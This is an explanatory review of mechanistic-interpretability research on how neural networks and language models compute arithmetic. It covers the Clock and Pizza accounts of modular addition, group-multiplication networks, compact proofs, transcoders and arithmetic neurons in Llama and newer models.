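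They prove that the inputs to a group of neurons form a disc if each neuron reads a and b with the same phase, and a torus if the phases are unrelated, whereas Clock produces a circle. A torus is a doughnut-shaped surface, and on it the angles of a and b remain separate.

They then checked trained networks in three ways. In a Clock model published by Zhong and colleagues, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza model. They also used persistent homology, which counts the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a cloud of points. A disc has counts of 1, 0 and 0, a circle 1, 1 and 0, and a torus 1, 2 and 1. Over 100 training runs for each design, the counts for the first layer of both kinds of transformer mostly matched a disc.

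Finally, they compared distributions over hundreds of networks, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. One comparison looked at which pair (a, b) activates each neuron most. Two others used measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate Clock from Pizza. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logits respond to changes in the two embeddings, and distance irrelevance measures how little the correct logit depends on a − b. For comparison, the table includes networks without attention that either add the two embeddings or keep them side by side:

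| Architectures compared | Strongest activation | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and separate embeddings | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Learned attention and separate embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

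The two kinds of transformer are closer to each other than to either alternative, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call them "very close to each other under all metrics". In their own table, they label the 0.775 a very strong difference. Individual networks of the two kinds overlap, so neither measure always distinguishes them.

Fits to the logits don't settle the question either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial data, the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 0.81 of the variance in logits generated from the other. This is because the formulas differ only by the factor |cos u|, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is ½, so the share explained is (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 0.81. A high R² for Clock is therefore weak evidence for that reading unless Pizza fits clearly worse.

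Both formulas have the form g(a − b) · cos(w(a + b − c)). In Clock g is constant, in Pizza it is |cos u|, and Yip and colleagues' main model falls between them. As descriptions of the outputs, Clock and Pizza are better seen as two points on a range than as two algorithms. But they differ in what the feedforward layer must compute, since it has to double an angle only if attention hasn't already multiplied the coordinates. The disc in the Clock model suggests that the feedforward layer performs most of the nonlinear computation there too. Attention contributes a little, since a few neurons in the learned-attention networks also receive a wave in the sum.

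In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues contrast their simple waves with the quadratic polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neurons. The two fits can both be right, because the simple waves describe the inputs to the ReLU and the polynomials describe its outputs.

### Shuffling five objects

The other dispute concerns a small network trained to combine reorderings of five objects. It receives two of the 120 possible reorderings and must name the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other. The reorderings form what mathematicians call a group, and addition modulo p is the same kind of task on a simpler group.

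Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Each shuffle x has a matrix ρ(x), such that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). The score for a candidate z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹, which is largest when z = xy, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock score is a special case. In their main model, two such families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

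Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and task but concluded that the network works by elimination. For example, a neuron might test whether the combined shuffle moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on where the first shuffle moves that object. It also receives the number for the place from which the second shuffle moves an object to place 1, with the opposite sign. The two numbers cancel if the places match. Otherwise their sum is nonzero, and either the neuron or a partner with reversed signs fires to rule the move out. Together, the 25 tests of this kind identify the combined shuffle.

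In 126 of 128 models, removing all the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what a pair computes with ReLU, and the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the 1 × 1 matrices that record whether a shuffle is odd or even.

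Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account had described part of what the same neurons compute. Some families of matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrix ρ(x) rearranges them just as the shuffle x rearranges the objects. A neuron's input from each shuffle x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of ρ(x)v, where v is one of these vectors. Wu and colleagues prove that a function of a shuffle has this form exactly when it combines entries from one family of matrices and is constant on cosets, the two properties noticed earlier.

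Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues found at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of the five vectors, and one direction that all these neurons share. This would also explain why networks learn one family of 4-by-4 matrices far more often than another of the same size, if the less common family has to shuffle at least ten vectors and so needs at least 100 neurons.

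To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that read a model's weights and return an accuracy it is guaranteed to reach. A more complete account should give a higher guarantee with less computation than trying every input. They ran the programs on 100 models:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
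| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models and almost no accuracy for about half. Many of the models it failed on visibly departed from it. Among the 55% of models that didn't visibly depart, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues speculate that some of the models that did depart replace the sum over pairs with a numerical integral, like the one Yip and colleagues described. They report no separate figure for the matrix account, which doesn't explain the ReLU step.

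The coset account's 0% result doesn't refute it, because the program has to assume the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been too pessimistic. Their repeat of Stander and colleagues' interventions weakens the account more. They used a model that the coset account can't describe and got results in the same direction, so the interventions don't single out cosets as the explanation.

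### Turning a table into waves

Tables and periodic functions are related in a similar way, and here the translation is exact. Take the rule "the sum ends in r". It equals 1 if the sum s ends in r and 0 otherwise, and with m = s − r it can also be written as

1/10 + (1/5)[cos(2πm/10) + cos(2πm/5) + cos(3 · 2πm/10) + cos(4 · 2πm/10)] + (1/10) cos(πm)

The waves have periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. They all peak when the last digit is r and cancel for every other digit:

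| Term | Last digit is r | One more | Two more | Five more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Period 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| Period 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Period 3.33 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Period 2.5 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Period 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wave can also be written as a table. A cosine of period 10 repeats every ten whole numbers, so it fits in a table with ten rows. This is why Stander and colleagues describe the Fourier transform as a change of basis, which rewrites the same list of numbers in terms of waves. Measuring a layer's outputs on a finite set of numbers therefore cannot show whether the layer uses waves or a table.

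However, the two versions can differ greatly in length. The rule "a + b ends in 5" takes ten entries as a table over pairs of last digits, or a constant and five waves. The rule "a × b ends in 1" takes only four table entries (1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 and 9 × 9), but by direct calculation it takes a constant and all 51 waves that exist on pairs of digits. Waves describe addition briefly because adding numbers adds angles. When a few waves describe a layer well, that is a real fact about the layer, even though a table could give the same outputs.

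The readings also suggest different ways to damage a layer. If a layer contains all ten rules for the last digit of a sum, removing the rule for 4 makes it fail on every sum ending in 4 and on no others. Removing the period-10 wave from the same layer lowers the right digit's score from 1 to 0.8 on every sum and raises the best wrong score to 0.2, so no sum fails. If a layer instead contains only the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, equally weighted, the right digit scores 3 and the best wrong one 0.5. Removing the period-2 circle leaves the right digit with a score of 2 and its two neighbours with 1.12 each. This resembles what happened when Feucht and colleagues zeroed Llama's parity neurons.

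A researcher can subtract either a rule or a wave from any layer's output, so being able to do both doesn't show which one the layer computes. Zeroing a few neurons and checking which of the two disappears is more informative. If zeroing one neuron harms only the sums that end in 8, the table describes that neuron better. If the harm is greatest for sums ending in 8, smaller for 7 and 9, and smaller still for 6 and 0, the neuron is closer to a wave.

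### A formal test of sameness

Sun and Toneva offer a general definition: two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two descriptions meet this definition depends on how much detail they contain. If they specify only the inputs and outputs, every network that adds correctly implements both, so Clock, Pizza and a table are all equivalent. If they specify every weight, hardly any two networks are equivalent. McCracken and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues disagree partly because they chose different levels of detail.

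Sun and Toneva approximate this by making variants of each model and comparing the variants using the linear-map score described earlier. Besides the sorting and counting programs, they tested the method on the task of naming who receives a gift. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, out of a maximum of 1.

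A test based on linear maps would treat ten units that each detect one last digit as equivalent to the full set of ten waves (the constant, a cosine and sine for each of four periods, and a cosine for period 2), because a linear map can convert either set into the other. But it would distinguish the ten detectors, which act as a full table, from a single circle of period 10, which is a short formula. A linear map can turn the detectors into the circle but can't turn the circle back into the detectors.

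The disc and the torus are also different by this standard, because summing coordinates flattens the torus into the disc and no linear map reverses this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count them as versions of one mechanism, because they require a linear map in only one direction.

### Numbers between the integers

Researchers on both sides studied GPT-J and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and some of their findings may describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is a cosine of period 10 with negative values cut to zero, and it peaks when the result ends in 8. Its strongest activations are exactly the results ending in 8, so Nikankin and colleagues' procedure could label it as implementing a rule. Conversely, the activation of a neuron that fires only for results ending in 8 contains a wave of period 10, so a search for periodic neurons could find it.

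Anyone with the recorded activations could tell these neurons apart by computing how much of each neuron's variance the period-10 wave explains. By direct calculation, it explains 86% for the cut-off cosine but only 22% for the strict detector. Measuring each neuron wouldn't settle what the whole layer does, because the combined output of many neurons can be a smooth wave even if each one is sharply tuned, or a sharp rule even if each one is a wave.

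The best test for the layer as a whole uses values between the integers, where the exact translation no longer holds. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix formula is defined for 16.5 as well as for 16. A researcher could replace GPT-J's representation of the first number with the helix points for 16, 16.1, 16.2 and so on up to 17, and record where the outputs of feedforward layers 14 to 18 fall on the period-10 circle for the sum. If the layers add angles, the output should move by about 3.6° at each step and stay the same distance from the centre. If they use narrow table entries, the output should stay near the position for 16 and then jump, or weaken halfway because no entry fits. Broad, overlapping entries could also produce smooth movement, but a table that adds correctly between its own entries would be nearly equivalent to a formula.

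In Llama, calendar questions would suit this test better than plain sums, because their two inputs are still separate when they enter layer 18. In both models, the researcher should measure the layers' outputs directly, since later layers may respond unpredictably to a number that no training example produced. The test would have to leave out the circle of period 2, because whole numbers occupy only two opposite points on it and training never required the models to handle the other points.

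## How much of a layer a reading explains, and how far it carries

A smooth response between whole numbers would be good evidence that a layer adds angles, but it wouldn't show how much of the layer's behaviour the angles account for, or whether the same neurons do the adding when a sum appears in a story or a line of code. In small networks, researchers can measure how much an interpretation explains by what it lets them prove about the network.

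### Understanding as a cheap guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that running a model on every input establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Running it on half of the inputs takes half the computation and, if it is right on all of them, guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%. They count an interpretation as understanding to the extent that it gives a better guarantee than this for the same amount of computation.

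Their test models are transformers with a single attention head and no feedforward layer, trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this description into programs like those that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later wrote for networks that shuffle five objects, and proved on paper that the programs never return more than a model's true accuracy. The length of a proof is then roughly the cost of running its program, and the time that researchers spend finding the interpretation doesn't count. These are averages over 151 models:

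| What the program uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (it tries all 16.8 million inputs) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The model's division into three separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The full description | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% takes only as much compute as running the model on four of the 16.8 million inputs. This saving matters more for longer inputs. In the podcast episode *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that trying every input takes about a minute when the input is four numbers, but would take roughly as long as training GPT-4 when it is 20 numbers.

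As with the coset account, proofs that take less compute guarantee less because they assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values possible. Small errors then add up quickly. A hundred random errors between −0.01 and 0.01 typically add up to about 0.06, but in the worst case they add up to 1. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the model contains a lot of noise that cancels out in practice, because proving that the noise always cancels takes a lot of compute.

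*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations found by any method, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But the grade also depends on how skillfully the proof is written. With the same simplification of the model, one proof that needs little compute guarantees 63% accuracy if the program handles the leftover errors carefully, but only 0.0003% if it handles them more crudely.

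The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work because it is interested in worst-case guarantees. ARC's *formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise* describes these guarantees as a way to rule out dangerous behaviour in situations nobody foresaw.

### A bound on the integral

Gross also told Filan that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. Gross's test models had no feedforward layer, but Yip and colleagues applied the standard to one. Checking their layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers takes on the order of 228 million multiplications (3,481 × 512 × 128). They aimed for a number of operations proportional to the sum of the weights and inputs, which is about 69,000.

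To get there, they bound the error of each rectangle in the integral without running the layer. They split the ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, as before, and study the second. Its curve is

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ)

Now lay the rectangles end to end in order of phase, so that rectangle i covers the interval from v_(i−1) to v_i and has height h(φ_i). Its error is at most the area between its flat top and the curve. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2 in either direction (mathematicians call 2 a Lipschitz constant of h), so at a distance d from φ_i the curve has moved up or down by at most 2d. This gives

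error of rectangle i ≤ 2 ∫ |x − φ_i| dx, for x from v_(i−1) to v_i

If the phase is at the centre of a rectangle of width m, the right-hand side is m²/2. But because the widths vary, laying the rectangles end to end can push one away from its own phase. If the phase lies outside the rectangle, at a distance D from its centre, the right-hand side is 2mD. (The printed formula swaps the cases of a phase inside and outside its rectangle, so the published figures are sound only if the code has them the right way round.)

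None of these expressions contains a, b or c, so a single sum over the neurons covers every possible input. Yip and colleagues add a term for the small differences between each output phase and twice the input phase. They also use the fact that h repeats every half turn, which lets them overlay the two halves of the circle and make the rectangles half as wide. The final bounds for their main model are:

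| Part of the layer | Frequency 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 | Error from replacing the integral with zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute-value half | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Whole ReLU | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The last column is a useful baseline because replacing the integral with zero requires no knowledge of the layer. For the absolute-value half, the bounds are between 0.48 and 0.70 of that baseline, so the interpretation guarantees some improvement. For the whole ReLU, one of the four bounds is worse than the baseline and another is only slightly better. Yip and colleagues prefer the first comparison because the linear half integrates to zero and is easy to describe separately, with a single 59-by-59 table. That is reasonable, but the success of the proof then depends partly on which piece of the layer they chose to bound.

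Results for other random seeds look similar. The median bound was 0.40, compared with the baseline of 0.85, and 99% of the bounds were better than the baseline. These figures cover only the 295 pairs of model and frequency with small measured errors, all from the 100 models whose neurons had matching frequencies, so the proof usually works where the integral already fits well.

### Why the bound is so loose

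The true errors in the main model are 3% to 5%, but the guaranteed error bounds are more than ten times as large. Yip and colleagues say this is because they don't completely understand the numerical integration.

The method accounts for some of the bound's looseness. Where the curve slopes upward, it lies below the rectangle's top on one side of the phase and above it on the other. The two areas between them nearly cancel, but the bound adds them. A short calculation (not in the paper) shows how much this loosens the bound. If the roughly 116 neurons at frequency 12 had evenly spaced phases and equally wide rectangles, the true error would be almost zero, but the same method would still give a bound of about 0.09.

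The actual bound at frequency 12 is 0.59, so most of the gap has another source. About 0.14 comes from output phases that aren't exactly twice the input phases. The rest arises because the rectangles are uneven and often lie away from their phases. In the trained network, a stretch with too much rectangle often sits next to one with too little, so the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know about this cancellation but have no computationally efficient way to calculate it.

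Randomly placed phases with equal weights would typically miss the integral by about 30%, as estimated earlier, while the proof only guarantees an error of at most 70%. The proof therefore shows which integral the neurons approximate, but doesn't explain the coordination between phases and sizes that makes the approximation good.

The bound also leaves out several smaller terms, including the neurons' biases and the parts of their inputs outside the main wave. Those parts include the secondary waves that make the model's logits look like Clock. Yip and colleagues list a complete bound as future work and don't convert the existing one into a guaranteed accuracy for the model.

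### Replacing layers in a language model

The studies of addition in GPT-J, Llama and Claude come with no guarantees of this kind. In March 2025, Gross told Filan that his group wasn't yet trying to prove things about models as large as GPT-4, though he had found no fundamental obstacle. One idea was to use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at all layers together. A proof would first calculate how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's features described its activations perfectly. It would then bound how far the features are from the real activations and how much that error could grow through the network. Checking each input separately would save no work, so the proof would also need to handle features one at a time and combine the results.

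An easier alternative to a proof is to replace part of the model and see what changes. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced a single feedforward layer with a transcoder and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, over 3.2 million tokens of web text. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well on this test as sparse autoencoders with similar numbers of active features.

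Average prediction error is not very sensitive to mistakes in arithmetic, though. In the largest of these models, replacing the layer's output with its average raised the error by less than 0.1, from about 3.1. If removing everything specific to the input has so little effect, a transcoder could get most sums wrong without raising the error much.

One advantage of transcoders over measurements on single prompts is that they show how two features are connected in general, including on untested prompts. This is possible because the direct effect of an early feature on a later one is the early feature's activation times a fixed number that depends only on the weights. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the analysis of 36 + 59 in Claude, found that these fixed connections were often hard to interpret because unrelated features interfere with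 one another. They still used the connections to study the addition of small numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a harder test, replacing all the feedforward layers with transcoders at once. This is harder because errors in an early layer change the inputs to every later one. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes the easiest predictions, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The 50% figure also doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which Lindsey and colleagues found the features for last digits.

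### What the error terms hide

Because the replacement is so imperfect, Ameisen and colleagues correct it before they draw a graph for a prompt. They add back the difference between each layer's real output and the transcoder's output as a constant. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors at their original values. The corrected model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

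Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which can influence later features but has no incoming edges. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the logit of 95 on the prompt "36+59=", and the transcoder's features account for 7 of that. The other 3 come from an error node, and the graph doesn't show how the layer produced them. If the layer used narrow table entries to produce the 7 and rotations on circles to produce the 3, a reader of the graph would see only the table entries.

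The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important nodes. With their usual settings, the resulting graph has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why.

The main safeguard is to change a feature's direction in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations. This test can confirm that a path exists in the model, but it doesn't show how much of the computation takes place outside that path.

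### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge one reason researchers adopted sparse features, the belief that circuits made of ordinary neurons would be too large to understand. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They measured faithfulness for circuits of different sizes and tested whether the behaviour disappeared when they removed only the circuit.

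About 200 of the model's roughly 450,000 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests, making this circuit about as small as those found with sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of a layer's output vector as its units, but the nonlinearity acts on the neurons' activations, before the layer adds up their contributions. Using those activations made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect eliminated the remaining difference in size.

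One reason to base numerical interpretations on the neurons themselves, as Yip and colleagues and Feucht and colleagues did, is that neurons reproduce the layer exactly. This leaves no error term that could contain an unexplained part of the computation. However, a short list of neurons does not explain the computation until someone describes what each neuron does.

The result may not fully apply to arithmetic. Choosing between "is" and "are" involves only two possible answers, while a sum in Llama can have a thousand. Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for a single operation, 16 times as many as for the verb choice. Some of that difference may come from their method of choosing neurons, so the arithmetic experiments are worth repeating with the newer method.

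### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Most studies of arithmetic in language models use bare sums such as "6+8=". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) examines whether the same neurons handle a sum when it appears as a word problem or as Python code. It covers all four basic operations in three models from the Llama 3 family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

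For each operation and format, the researchers took 100 prompts that the model answered correctly and ranked the neurons by activation patching. They kept only the neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats. The overlap was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell when more were included, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are specific to one format.

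The test of the shared neurons used another 100 prompts. The model kept nearly all of its faithfulness on addition and subtraction once the lists included 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, even though all other feedforward neurons in the later layers were set to their averages. Multiplication and division needed more shared neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The early layers and attention stayed intact throughout, so the shared neurons are enough only for the late part of the computation.

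Models can be much better at a problem in one format than another. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues used such differences for a transfer test. They took a problem that the model solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one:

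| Operation | Failures corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Addition and subtraction | over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80% to 85% |
| Division, from word problems | about 90% |
| Division, from code | varies, and falls as the set of neurons grows |

Random neurons corrected almost none of the failures. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a circuit shared across formats, not from a separate circuit for each format.

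The transfer shows only that later layers can read the result in the same form whatever the format of the prompt, not that the earlier steps, which combine the two numbers being added, are the same. A successful run already contains the right answer, so copying neurons that encode the answer should fix the output however the failed run went wrong. Most of these neurons do seem to encode answers. On addition in symbols, about 79% of the rule labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to the shared neurons describe the result, such as its range or its last digits, and a minority describe the numbers being added.

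The evidence that each neuron keeps its role across formats is mixed. Naganna and colleagues labelled the neurons separately in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure. Since a neuron can have several labels, they measured the overlap between two formats by dividing the number of shared labels by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.75, far above chance, but only 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats. That share was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations.

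A neuron can keep the same label across formats even if its role changes, because each label covers a family of rules. For example, a neuron that responds to even results when problems are written in symbols, and to multiples of 5 when they are written in code, would be labeled "result modulo" in both cases. I therefore think the location of the arithmetic neurons is well established across formats, but their exact function is much less so.

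Like Nikankin and colleagues, they used only answers that fit into one token. For a longer answer, the model has to produce the first token before the rest, even though a carry from the later digits can change what that first token should be. The experiments don't test whether neurons that help produce the answer 14 also help produce one token of a longer answer.

### Newer models and whole subjects

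Evidence from newer models is broader but less specific. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, published in August, looked for neurons that contribute consistently throughout a subject such as mathematics or programming. They studied Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3.1-32B as well as Llama 3.1 8B. At each token of a model's answers, they measure how far a neuron's contribution points in the same direction as the output of its whole layer:

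e = a · (w · d)

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its writing vector and d is the layer's output scaled to length 1. They average e over all tokens, subtract a penalty for uncertainty and rank the neurons. They also skip neurons that rank highly on Wikipedia text, to remove those that support language in general.

In OLMo, they zeroed the feedforward neurons that ranked highest on a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500:

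| Test | Unmodified | Top 1% per layer zeroed | Top 5% per layer zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 86% | 57% | 7% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 80% | 14% | 7% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 49% | 40% | 38% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 85% | 83% | 78% |

The damage is concentrated in mathematics and extends to problems that were not used to choose the neurons. Attention showed a much weaker separation between subjects. The top 1% of feedforward neurons also overlapped less across subjects than their attention counterparts (0.085 compared with 0.264 on the overlap measure described above). This suggests that feedforward layers contain the more specialised components in these newer models too.

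Results on MATH-500 and AMC are weak evidence of how feedforward neurons handle numbers, because both tests call for written solutions, in which most tokens aren't the results of sums. A neuron could rank highly because it helps with notation or with keeping an argument in order. It is also hard to infer a lost ability from a lower score. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing only five feedforward neurons per layer, chosen for programming and without the Wikipedia filter, reduced accuracy on one coding test from 84% to exactly 0%. On the coding test used to choose the neurons, accuracy fell only from 82% to 74%. This difference looks more like a problem with the form of the answers than a loss of the ability to program.

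The ranking could also miss some of the neurons that matter most for arithmetic. A neuron that acts as one entry in a table of last digits applies to only one pair of digits in 100. Even if it supplied its layer's whole output on those sums, its average contribution over all sums would be only 1% of that output. A neuron that follows a wave around a circle contributes on most sums, so by this rough estimate it would score far higher. Researchers who used this method to search Qwen or OLMo for arithmetic neurons might therefore find waves but few table entries, even in a model that relied on both.
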